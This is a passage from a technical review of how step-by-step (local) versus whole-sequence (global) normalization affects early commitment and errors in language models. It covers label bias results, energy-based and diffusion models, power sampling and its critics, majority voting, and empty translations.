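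The two positions are closer than they sound. Blondel and colleagues' theorem concerns the average loss over all possible graphs, and a model that guesses among five arms has not minimized that loss, because each guess adds log 5, or about 1.6. The star-graph models had minimized the loss only on their training graphs, presumably by memorizing the first nodes. The theorem thus establishes that a better solution exists under the same objective, the experiment shows that training can fall far short of it, and neither result implies that the softmax is at fault.

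In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide a useful test because they changed only the training data and kept the architecture, local normalization and teacher forcing the same. In some examples, they inserted a copy of a later part of the path, between special markers, before the difficult first node. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms of length 5, plain next-token training gave accuracies of 50%, 20% and 5%. Training on the rearranged data raised all three to 100%, even when the model wrote its answer in the ordinary way without first stating a goal.

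Longer arms were harder. With two arms of length 10, ordinary generation stayed near 50%, while a model that first wrote out a later part of the path reached 91%. As in Lin and colleagues' analysis, intermediate text helped when it came before the decision.

### Imitation over long answers

Researchers in imitation learning have a separate body of theory on how much a step-by-step learner's performance suffers as its outputs get longer. They study programs that copy an expert's recorded behaviour. Teacher forcing is one example, where the expert is whoever wrote the text and each token is an action. According to the traditional analysis, a learner's small mistakes will lead it into situations the expert never faced, where it makes more mistakes.

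Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this analysis is too pessimistic for the loss that language models use. Let H be the number of steps, n the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward and M the number of candidate models. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation, the two bounds on the reward that the learner loses are, up to a constant factor:

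- traditional analysis: R × H × log M / n
- Foster and colleagues: R × log M / n

If the reward is a single grade for the whole answer, R stays fixed and the new bound doesn't depend on length. If every step is rewarded, R grows with H, and the bound grows linearly with length instead of quadratically. The improvement comes from analysing complete sequences. The logarithmic losses at successive tokens add up to the loss for the complete answer, so a low total limits how far the learner's whole-answer distribution can be from the expert's.

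They tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the learner's shortfall did not grow with the number of steps. In simplified text-generation experiments, the shortfall was also largely independent of length, although the pattern was less clear.

The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly and log M doesn't grow too much with length, which it won't if the same network handles every step. Human authors are also less predictable than the expert in these formulas. For experts that choose at random, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when there is a reward at every step.

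Hard lookahead terms would violate the condition that a candidate matches the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when no candidate fits the data, next-token training can do worse than the best candidate by a factor proportional to the sequence length. In the worst case, efficient algorithms are unlikely to do much better. Part of the penalty for length therefore comes from the limits of efficient learning, and a new training objective would not easily remove it. The paper also questions whether the kind of mismatch it studies meaningfully describes language-model training, so its worst case may not be typical.

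### Planning inside trained models

There is some evidence that real models learn to look ahead. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a model to predict several tokens at once, it became accurate on the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, as we would expect if it was working backwards from the endpoint.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features representing "rabbit" and "habit", two candidate rhymes, were active before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that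 led up to "green". The model's early representation of the last word therefore influenced the words before it.

This is lookahead in a model that writes one token at a time through an ordinary softmax, but we can't infer from it how accurate the lookahead is when the model has to choose between "Yes" and "No". To plan a rhyme, the model needs to have a suitable word available by the end of the first line, whereas starting with the correct answer about 9677 would require it to have finished an arithmetic test before writing that answer.

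## Comparisons of models trained step by step and on whole sequences

If the label bias theorem matters in practice, global normalization should help most when a model must make decisions before reading its whole input. Three research groups have trained local and global models with both partial and whole input, and their results fit this prediction.

| Task and measure | Partial input: local | Partial input: global | Whole input: local | Whole input: global |
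|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, words linked correctly (Andor and colleagues) | 81.35% | 93.60% | 93.07% | 94.01% |
| Tagging, words tagged correctly (Goyal and colleagues) | 83.35% | 85.50% | 92.78% | 92.63% |
| Speech recognition, word errors (Variani and colleagues) | 4.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because some of these researchers changed the training procedure along with the normalization.

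### Parsing and shortening sentences

Andor and colleagues trained parsers, which analyse a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. In the partial-input test, the parsers could use only the sentence up to the current word for each decision. Beam search improved the local parser from 76.96% to 81.35%, still more than 12 points behind the global parser. The global parser did almost as well as it did with lookahead, which gives a parser access to later words, because it could drop wrong analyses once later words provided evidence against them. With lookahead, the local parser came within a point of the global parser.

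They also trained models to shorten news sentences by labelling each word "keep" or "drop", using only a window of words around the current one. The local model produced exactly the reference version for 30.51% of sentences with greedy decoding and 31.19% with beam search, compared with 35.16% for the global model. But beam search sometimes led the local model to drop every word. For a sentence about the former Pakistani leader Pervez Musharraf appearing in court, greedy decoding found a shortened version with a probability of 0.13, while beam search returned an empty one with a probability of 0.16. The global model gave the empty version a probability below 0.0001.

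This mistake came from the model's probabilities rather than from a search error, which happens when a decoder misses an output more probable than the one it returns. Here, beam search found a more probable output than greedy decoding had, and an exact search would also have ranked the empty version above the greedy one.

Label bias explains how this can happen. Once the model has dropped the opening words, it can assign nearly all the probability to dropping each of the next ones, so each further drop barely lowers the probability of the path. The sentence has 20 words and punctuation marks, so an average probability of about 0.91 per drop is enough to reach 0.16. A version that keeps some words includes choices with lower probabilities. In the terms introduced earlier, the empty version beats the greedy output on the probability test but fails the retraining test.

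The two kinds of model differed in more than normalization. Andor and colleagues produced a global model by further training a locally trained network, with newly tuned settings. They approximated Z(x) by summing over the outputs in the beam plus the correct one. If the correct output fell out of the beam partway through, they updated the network on the part completed so far. The extra training therefore also adapted the network to beam search. It helped more when it could change more of the network. On one set of newspaper sentences, applying it to the final layer alone raised the parser's accuracy from 93.32% to 93.45%, while applying it to the whole network raised accuracy to 94.38%.

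### Separating normalization from search

Goyal and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the local models with beam search too. Ordinary beam search either keeps a candidate or discards it, which gives training no useful gradient. They replaced these choices with weighted mixtures of candidates, so that training could use mistakes in the final output to adjust the scores at every earlier step. The loss counts the wrong tokens in that output, so training the global model doesn't require computing Z(x). The two models differ in that the local one passes its scores through a softmax before the search compares them.

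Their tagging task assigns each word one of 1,284 detailed grammatical categories. A network that reads from left to right gives the tagger partial input, and one that reads in both directions gives it the whole sentence. With partial input, a model trained by teacher forcing reached 73.83% accuracy. Further training with beam search brought the local model to 83.35% and the global model to 85.50%. The local model therefore achieved more than four fifths of the global model's improvement without any change in normalization. Some of the 12-point gap between Andor and colleagues' parsers may also come from training with beam search.

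Even the remaining two points depended on the starting model. The softmax cancels any uniform shift in the scores, so an ordinary network's raw scores are unreliable without it. When beam search used the raw scores of an ordinary translation model, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 27.62 to 4.30. Goyal and colleagues therefore also prepared a self-normalized starting model, using a penalty that kept the sum of the exponentiated scores close to 1 at every step. The tagging figures above come from taggers trained from this model. With an ordinary starting model, the local and global taggers tied at 83.9% on partial input.

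The starting model mattered even more for translating German into English, where every model read the whole German sentence:

| Starting model | BLEU, local | BLEU, global |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.28 | 26.24 |
| Self-normalized | 27.71 | 29.27 |

Each method scores at least 1.5 points higher than the other when training starts from the initialization that suits it. Goyal and colleagues take the self-normalized results as evidence that global normalization helps when the search is approximate. In those results, the global model also produced translations at 96% of the reference length, compared with 92% for the local model, which suggests that the global model was less prone to stopping early. But the best global and local models differ by only 0.01 points, so their scores are no reason to prefer the global one.

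Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing*, found a similar pattern in models that turn English requests into code. These models read the whole request before building the program one grammar rule at a time. The researchers used a beam of 20 to find wrong programs and trained the model to score the correct program above them by a fixed margin, without computing Z(x). This raised the share of exactly correct outputs on a dataset of air-travel requests from 75.63% to 76.32%, and the BLEU score on a dataset of Python snippets from 25.84 to 27.08. On Spider, a set of database queries, accuracy fell from 73.79% to 73.69%.

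The Spider model used a large pretrained network to read the request, while the other two used small recurrent networks. Huang and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network already learned the step-by-step probabilities well enough to leave little room for improvement. If they are right, global normalization should help today's far larger models even less. But Spider also had about twice as many training examples as the air-travel dataset and nearly four times as many as the Python one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

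### Live speech and an exact normalizer

The speech experiment by Variani and colleagues is the cleanest of the three because it needs no approximation of Z(x). Each score could depend on the audio and on at most the two previous labels. With 32 possible labels, there are only 1 + 32 + 32², or 1,057, possible histories, so the researchers could merge paths and compute the sum exactly. They trained all the models from scratch on the same 960 hours of speech. The live and offline networks differed only in whether they could use later audio.

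On clear recordings, global normalization reduced the live recognizer's word errors by about a fifth and made no difference offline. On more difficult recordings, the live error rate fell from 11.0% to 9.5%, and both offline models had an error rate of 6.7%.

Part of the gain on the difficult recordings could disappear with better decoding, though. These figures come from a decoder that picks the single most probable alignment of a transcript with the audio. When Variani and colleagues instead added up the probabilities of alignments that spell the same text, the local live model's error rate on the difficult recordings fell to 9.7%, only 0.2 points above the global model's. They expect this method to improve the global model too, but had not yet adapted it to that model's unrestricted scores. On clear recordings the new decoder did not help the local model, so the global model's advantage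 there is more secure.

### Scoring whole passages of text

Like the offline recognizer, a chatbot has its whole input before it starts producing output, so these results give little reason to expect large gains from changing its normalization alone. Direct comparisons on open-ended text are harder because nobody can merge paths to compute Z(x).

*Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation*, from 2020, describes one way around this. The researchers kept an ordinary language model fixed and multiplied its probability for a continuation by a correction:

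P(continuation) = P_LM(continuation) × exp(−E) / Z

Here P_LM is the language model's probability, and E is a single number that a second network computes from the finished passage. The researchers trained this second network to distinguish human-written continuations from ones the language model produced. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this training gives exactly the correction needed to match human text. It doesn't require Z, which the researchers estimated afterwards from 100,000 sampled continuations. Each prompt had 120 tokens and each continuation had 40.

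The comparison used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better. On news text, a single local model of 408 million parameters scored 13.92. A global model of about the same total size scored about 13.8 when its second network also read from left to right, and about 12.4 when that network could read in both directions. Most of the advantage over the local model therefore came from reading in both directions. Global normalization makes this possible, since a network that scores finished text can use later words to score earlier ones, but normalizing once instead of at every step added little by itself.

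The effect of normalization looks larger against a second baseline, a local model the researchers built by combining the fixed language model with another left-to-right network trained by teacher forcing. Its perplexity was 14.89, about a point worse than that of the global model with the same two-network design. Which baseline is fairer depends on whether we want to match the design or use the best local model of that size.

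For 56% of 333 news prompts, more human raters preferred the bidirectional version's continuation than preferred the large local model's. An earlier left-to-right version did no better than chance against a local model of the same size. Neither perplexity nor these preferences show whether the continuations contained fewer false statements. The method also relies on the original language model to supply good candidates, because the researchers generated text by drawing 10,000 continuations from that model and using E to pick one.

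### Energy-based methods that still predict one token at a time

Some recent methods are called "energy-based" but keep next-token prediction. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) introduced energy-based fine-tuning, which trains a language model on its own continuations.

For each prompt, the model writes several continuations of 8 tokens. A frozen copy of the original model reads each of them, as well as the real continuation, and converts each into a list of numbers based on its internal activity. Write φ₁ to φₙ for the lists from the model's own n continuations, and φ* for the list from the real one. The reward for continuation j is

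rⱼ = 2 φⱼ · φ* − (2 / (n − 1)) × (sum of φⱼ · φₖ over the other continuations k)

The dot product is large when two continuations have similar features. The reward therefore favours continuations that resemble the real text and penalizes those that resemble the model's other attempts. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce the same safe continuation every time.

The name comes from the energy-based model that training would ideally produce, as in reinforcement learning, if it included a penalty for drifting from the original model. Jelassi and colleagues left out this penalty in their experiments, and the model they trained was an ordinary autoregressive one with a softmax at every step.

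The table gives the best results for each of three ways of fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100,000 programming problems. "Loss" is the average next-token loss on correct solutions that were not in the training data.

| Training | Problems solved, greedy decoding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.4% | 0.338 |
| Teacher forcing | 48.3% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 0.774 |
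| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 0.207 |

Energy-based fine-tuning has a lower loss than teacher forcing, which is surprising because teacher forcing minimizes this same loss on the training data. With rich enough features, the two objectives have the same ideal solution. The difference in loss must come from how training approaches that solution and how well the result generalizes. This supports the view that an autoregressive model can fall well short of what its architecture and softmax allow.

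The companion article *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the weakness of teacher forcing to exposure bias and the errors that compound from it. The results are consistent with this explanation, and the benefits extended to continuations much longer than 8 tokens. But the reward also carries more information than the identity of the next token, which could help even if exposure bias were harmless. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations because they did not vary the errors in the model's context. They measured whether programs worked and how good translations were, not whether the model made factual claims it would reject elsewhere.

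Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, changed the architecture but kept the ordinary next-token loss. Their network starts from a random prediction of the next token, computes an energy that measures how badly the prediction fits the text so far, and repeatedly adjusts the prediction to lower the energy. It can therefore use more computation on a difficult token. The energy applies to one next-token prediction at a time, so the experiment does not test the effect of normalizing over complete answers.

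One of these models had a perplexity of 33.43 on its training corpus, slightly worse than the 31.36 of a standard transformer. It did better on three of four other datasets, including one of school mathematics problems, where its perplexity was 43.3 and the transformer's was 49.6. Gladstone and colleagues focused on perplexity because models this small rarely got the answers right.

Adding up next-token energies does not seem to produce a useful score for longer text. In the 2026 paper *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, researchers had a small energy-based transformer produce eight candidate series of predictions and kept the one with the lowest total energy. Perplexity fell by only 0.020%.

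### Models that fill in text out of order

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks instead of generating text from left to right. At each step, they predict the missing tokens from everything visible so far and fill in some of the blanks. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes how they typically fill several at once, choosing the positions where the model is most confident. This is not global normalization either, because each blank has its own probability distribution. *BackPlay* (2026) points out that tokens chosen in the same step can conflict even when each is plausible by itself.

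These models could in principle avoid early commitment by planning the whole answer and revising it. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with autoregressive models of similar size to test whether the diffusion models make fewer false claims. Another language model judged the outputs, and its judgments matched those of human annotators in about 88% of a sample.

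| Measure | LLaMA-3 (autoregressive) | LLaDA (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 (autoregressive) | Dream (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, among factual questions attempted | 85.94% | 95.13% | 89.06% | 92.54% |
| Claims in long answers that the source supports | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.35% | 87.10% | 94.05% | 98.50% |

The diffusion models did worse on every measure. The comparison of Dream with Qwen2.5 is the more informative one because Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and so had the same initial knowledge. Dream's disadvantage is also smaller. But Guo and Tan acknowledge that retraining Qwen2.5 as a diffusion model could have damaged some of that knowledge.

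These results show that abandoning left-to-right generation does not by itself reduce false claims. They provide much less evidence about the effect of revision because, as *Finish First, Perfect Later* (2025) explains, LLaDA and Dream cannot change a token once they have accepted it. Guo and Tan suspect that early errors persist and distort the rest of the answer, much as in an autoregressive model.

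One kind of failure looks like early commitment in a different order. LLaDA and Dream sometimes fill in a stray number or programming keyword far ahead, then produce text that leads up to it and drifts from the question. In a sample of 200 faulty outputs, annotators found this in 38% of LLaDA's and 58% of Dream's.

Results were mixed for versions tuned to follow instructions. A newer diffusion model, LLaDA2.0-mini, treated 39% of invented names as real, compared with 80% for the autoregressive model it started from. But 46% of its refusals used the same stock phrase, so the difference may come from the tuning.

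*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares image descriptions from Dimple, a diffusion model, and LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model trained on the same data. Of the objects that Dimple mentioned, 19.59% were not in the image, compared with 14.50% for LLaVA-Next. Dimple's rate fell to 16.23% when it generated text in an autoregressive style. Changing only the decoding, not the training, therefore removed about two thirds of the gap.

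To correct itself, a diffusion model must be able to identify wrong tokens as well as erase them. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty to standard training, in which the model predicts only the blanks and so never learns to distinguish correct visible tokens from incorrect ones. Some methods turn visible tokens back into blanks at random. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) notes that these methods need many extra steps because they do not identify which tokens are wrong, and instead trains a model to find likely errors and replace them.

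Revision can improve the text considerably. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports a score of 0.04 for a diffusion model without revision and 0.76 for an autoregressive model. With revision, the diffusion model's score rose from 0.40 at 1,024 steps to 0.66 at 4,096. It is unclear whether revision also makes the claims more accurate, and Guo and Tan leave tests of the newer correction methods to future work.

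## Decoding by next-token and by whole-sequence probability

The comparisons so far changed the model. Researchers test the decoder by keeping one trained model fixed and changing only the rule that picks its tokens. If a new rule corrects wrong answers, missing knowledge cannot explain those errors under the old rule.

Sampling at temperature 1 draws exactly from the model's distribution over complete answers, so the choice between next-token and whole-sequence probability starts to matter when we sharpen that distribution to favour more probable answers.

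### Two ways to sharpen one model

Sharpening raises probabilities to a power α greater than one, then rescales them to sum to one again. Temperature sampling does this at every token, with T = 1/α. The power distribution does it once, for complete answers. If the model gives an answer of n tokens the probability p(y), the sharpened probabilities are:

low temperature: p(y)ᵅ / (D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ)

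power distribution: p(y)ᵅ / D

D₁, D₂ and so on are each the sum of the powered probabilities of every possible next token at that step, so they depend on the text written so far. D is the sum of p(y′)ᵅ over every possible answer y′, so it is the same for all answers to the prompt. The numerators are identical, and Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, trace the whole difference between the two distributions to whether they are normalized at each token or only once. Local and global normalization differ in the same way, except that here both distributions come from one model.

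Suppose that answers have two tokens, each of them a or b. The model gives "aa" a probability of 0, "ab" 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" 0.28 each, so it starts with a 44% of the time. With α = 2, the two rules give:

| Answer | p(y)² | Low temperature divides by | Low-temperature probability | Power distribution divides by | Power probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.1936 | 0.5072 × 1 = 0.5072 | 38.2% | 0.3504 | 55.3% |
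| ba | 0.0784 | 0.5072 × 0.5 = 0.2536 | 30.9% | 0.3504 | 22.4% |
| bb | 0.0784 | 0.5072 × 0.5 = 0.2536 | 30.9% | 0.3504 | 22.4% |

After a, the model has only one continuation, so the second divisor is 1² = 1. After b, it has two equally likely continuations, so the divisor is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the weight of every answer that starts with b. As a result, low temperature reduces the share of answers starting with a from 44% to 38%, whereas the power distribution raises it to 55%.

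Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference one token at a time. Under the power distribution, the probability of a next token is proportional to

p(token | text so far)ᵅ × ζ(token)

where ζ is the sum of p(continuation)ᵅ over all the ways the text could continue after that token. In the example, ζ is 1 for a and 0.5 for b, and the products are 0.1936 and 0.1568, which again gives a 55%. The logarithm of ζ is the lookahead term from Blondel and colleagues' formula, applied to scores of α × log p. Low-temperature sampling leaves this term out. For the last token there is nothing left to look ahead to, and the two rules agree.

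Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, prove that low-temperature sampling and the power distribution can be nearly disjoint even when answers are only two tokens long. For example, suppose a model starts with the token *a* one time in eleven and always continues in the same way. Otherwise, it starts with *b* and picks evenly among 10,000 continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling starts with *a* about 1% of the time, while the power distribution does so about 99% of the time.

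This arithmetic does not favour true answers over false ones. The power distribution helped in the toy model of the 9677 question because the true answer had one wording and the false answer had six. But suppose that, in the example above, *a* begins a false answer with one stock wording and *b* begins a true answer that the model can word in two ways. The power distribution then makes the false answer more likely, while low temperature makes it less likely. Whether whole-sequence sharpening improves real answers is an empirical question.

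### Karan and Du's sampler

Like Z(x), D is infeasible to compute for answers of realistic length. Karan and Du (2025), in the original *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1950s physics that needs only the ratio of two probabilities. With α = 4, their procedure is:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a position in the text at random. Keep everything before it and write a new ending of the same length, again at temperature 1/4.
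3. Compute the acceptance probability A = min(1, [p(new)ᵅ / p(old)ᵅ] × [q(old) / q(new)]). Here p is the model's probability for the whole text, and q is the probability that sampling at temperature 1/4 would produce that ending.
4. Replace the old text with the new one with probability A. Otherwise keep the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then return to step 1 until the answer is complete.

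In step 3, D cancels from the first ratio. The second ratio corrects for low-temperature sampling, which proposes some endings too often. In the two-token example with α = 2, suppose the current text is "bb" and the sampler proposes "ab". The first ratio is 0.1936 / 0.0784, or about 2.47, and the second is 0.309 / 0.382, or about 0.81. Their product is 2, so the sampler always accepts. For the reverse move the product is 0.5, so the sampler accepts half the time. In the long run, the current text starts with "a" 55% of the time.

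Karan and Du tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
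| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling comes within four points of reinforcement learning on MATH500, without any training. It scores higher on programming, but that comparison favors power sampling because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. For another model, Phi-3.5-mini, the same mathematical training reduced the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while power sampling raised it to 73.2%.

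Much of the gain does not depend on whole-sequence probability, however. On MATH500, low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling adds to ordinary sampling, so sharpening each token separately, with no lookahead, helped far more than it hurt. Judging complete texts can account for at most the remaining 5.8 points. With ten proposals per block and answers averaging 679 tokens, power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

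These scores also measure only whether final answers are correct. Karan and Du did not take the false steps from wrong solutions and ask the model about them in a fresh session, so we cannot tell whether power sampling removes claims that the model would reject or makes better guesses where the model has no settled answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest using beam search on questions like the one about 9677, but this is untested, and a test would also need to ask the model about its false claims in a fresh session.

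### Returning to an early decision

If a solution goes wrong at an early choice, the sampler can recover only by cutting the text at or before that choice. Zhou and colleagues point out that a random cut rarely falls that early. In a solution of 1,000 tokens whose first real decision is at token 10, only about one cut in a hundred is early enough to change that decision. The others mostly rewrite details of an approach the model has already chosen.

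To find better places to cut, the method uses the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many continuations are plausible. Entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, so the method cuts at a token with probability proportional to the fourth power of the rise in entropy there. An extra factor in the acceptance rule keeps the target distribution the same.

They also prove that cutting at decisions can be much faster than cutting at random in an idealized case, where a solution consists of k decisions separated by forced steps and all complete solutions are about equally probable. Cutting at decisions then takes a number of steps proportional to k, while random cutting takes at least on the order of the solution's length divided by the position of the first decision. For the 1,000-token solution with five decisions, that is roughly 5 steps compared with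 100.

Entropy rises mark decision points less reliably in real text. Zhou and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label cuts on MATH500 without knowing which method had made them. It labeled only 19.6% of the cuts at entropy rises as falling at a decision point, compared with 5.6% of random cuts. When the researchers generated 16 new endings from each of several positions, the fraction of distinct final answers was 0.63 where entropy rose most and 0.47 where it rose least.

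In their tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 68.3% of the MATH500 problems at low temperature, 73.1% with random cuts and 79.0% with cuts at entropy rises. This is some of the most direct evidence that premature decisions reduce a fixed model's accuracy, since the two cutting rules have the same target and differ mainly in how often they reopen such decisions. But the benefit depends on the model. The newer Qwen3-8B-Base solved 79.5% with random cuts and 80.2% with cuts at entropy rises, a difference that could easily be chance.

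### Whether the samplers reach their target

Azizi and colleagues built a faster sampler that writes 64 candidates in parallel at temperature 1/α. After each token, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the divisor for that step, to undo the division in temperature sampling. From time to time, it discards candidates with low weights and copies those with high ones. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 76.1% and took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du's sampler took about 18 times as long on the same equipment, because its steps must run one after another.

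Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, accept that power-sampling methods improve accuracy but dispute the reason. They argue that the samplers help simply by selecting probable texts, and that with a realistic amount of computation they do not come close to sampling from the power distribution.

Karan and Du's method runs into difficulty because two alternative endings can differ in log-probability by tens of units. A difference of 10 makes one ending about 22,000 times as probable as the other, and raising this ratio to the fourth power makes it far larger. The sampler then almost never accepts a less probable text, so it soon gets stuck. Talwar and colleagues saw this happen in runs of 400 steps.

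The parallel method has a similar problem. With α = 4, a few candidates carried most of the weight, so that within 64 tokens the 64 candidates were worth only about 8 independent ones. By the end, all of them descended from 6 distinct beginnings. Varying α from 1.5 to 4 also barely changed the probabilities of the resulting texts, although it changes the target distribution a great deal.

If selection explains the gains, a cruder selection rule should also produce them. Best-of-N sampling generates N complete answers at low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Talwar and colleagues also tried a version with resampling, which generates 16 answers in parallel and replaces them every 64 tokens with copies of the four most probable partial answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

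| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Phi-3.5-mini, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Parallel power sampler | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Model trained to match the power distribution | did not converge | 78.4% | 43.6% |

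On the base model, best-of-N with resampling gains 6.9 points over low temperature, compared with 7.5 for the parallel sampler. But on GPQA it does worse than low temperature for all three models, so it can't reliably replace the parallel sampler on every task.

The last row of the table tests the power distribution more directly. Talwar and colleagues trained each model with a reward based on the original model's log-probability for the complete answer, and a penalty for drifting from the original. The ideal result of this training is exactly the power distribution. They started from the low-temperature version of each model, so training only had to learn the lookahead factor ζ. The trained model still normalizes at every token.

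Learning this factor gave mixed results. Compared with low-temperature decoding, the instruction-tuned Qwen model gained 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.9 on GPQA, while Phi-3.5-mini gained 1.9 points on MATH500 and lost 0.2 on GPQA. The base model's answers became far too short.

Zhou and colleagues provide evidence that simple selection is not the full explanation. They generated answers for best-of-N until it had used at least as many tokens as their own sampler. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their sampler scored 78.8%, compared with 75.7% for best-of-N at temperature 1 and 74.4% at low temperature. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the scores were 80.1%, 78.2% and 74.4%. Their sampler lost in only one of six settings, a programming test where it scored 58.9% and low-temperature best-of-N scored 61.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But they compared their sampler only with best-of-N that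 selects among finished answers. The version with resampling, which was Talwar and colleagues' strongest on MATH500 for two of the three models, remains a possible explanation.

The results on both sides of this dispute suggest that decoding one token at a time misses useful information in the probabilities of longer texts. The sides disagree about whether the power distribution is the right way to use that information, which matters less for early commitment. Best-of-N with resampling doesn't sample from the power distribution, but like beam search, it waits until the model has written more text before judging the beginning.

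### More probability on correct solutions, and worse answers

Many systems sample several solutions and return the most common final answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling can undermine this kind of vote.

Suppose a model can reach the right answer by three solutions, each with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer by one solution with probability 0.3. The right answer is more probable, by 0.6 to 0.3. The power distribution with α = 4 weights each solution by the fourth power of its probability, which is 0.0016 for each correct solution and 0.0081 for the wrong one. The wrong answer now leads by 0.0081 to 0.0048, because sharpening favors the most probable single solution over the three that agree.

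Yang and colleagues tested three models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics and physics. They drew eight solutions per problem at temperature 1. Ordinary voting gave each solution one vote. Power voting weighted each solution by p(y)³ to estimate its share under the power distribution with α = 4. Programs have no short final answer to count, so the researchers used a related rule for them. Power voting did worse than ordinary voting in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. In the worst case, accuracy on mathematics fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% the same model achieved with a single solution.

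In one representative setting, sharpening raised the total probability of correct solutions from 0.433 to 0.464, so a single sample was more likely to be right. Wrong solutions had been spread over many different answers, however, and sharpening concentrated them on one. The correct answer's lead over the most probable wrong answer therefore fell from 0.132 to −0.072, which made the vote more likely to be wrong.

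The strength of this effect also varies from problem to problem. If two solutions differ by 1 in log-probability, weighting by p(y)³ favours the more probable one by an additional factor of about 20. If they differ by 10, the factor is about 10¹³, and the less probable solution has almost no influence on the vote. Solutions in this experiment could run to 16,384 tokens, so gaps of this size were probably common. To address this, Yang and colleagues rank the eight solutions by probability and give higher ranks a limited bonus that levels off near the top. This method beat ordinary voting in five of nine cases, tied in one, and never lost by more than about one point.

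The vote and the power distribution can favor different answers, as they did in the toy model of the 9677 question, because the vote is over final answers and the power distribution is over exact wordings.

### When the most probable text is empty

As α increases, the power distribution concentrates on the single most probable text. A decoder that found this text would make no search errors, so any remaining mistakes would come from the model. Finding it is usually impractical, but Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found it for machine translation in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Exact search is possible because a text's probability can never rise as the text grows, so the search can discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

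They found that beam search missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences, and that the most probable translation was often empty. Because of the search errors, users did not see a worse error in the model. A survey from the same year, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), describes a milder version of the problem. For one English-to-German system, translation quality peaked when beam search kept 10 candidates. Larger beams found more probable translations, but these were too short.

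The empty output resembles the empty sentence that Andor and colleagues' local model produced by dropping every word, but label bias is not the obvious explanation here, because a translation model reads the whole source sentence before producing any output. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) points to label smoothing, a common training technique that makes a model less confident in the correct token. It lowers the probability of each token in a human translation by about 5 percentage points. If a model would otherwise be nearly certain of every token, a 30-token translation keeps only about 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of its probability. An empty translation is a single end marker, so this loss does not accumulate. Without label smoothing, the human translation was generally more probable than the empty one.

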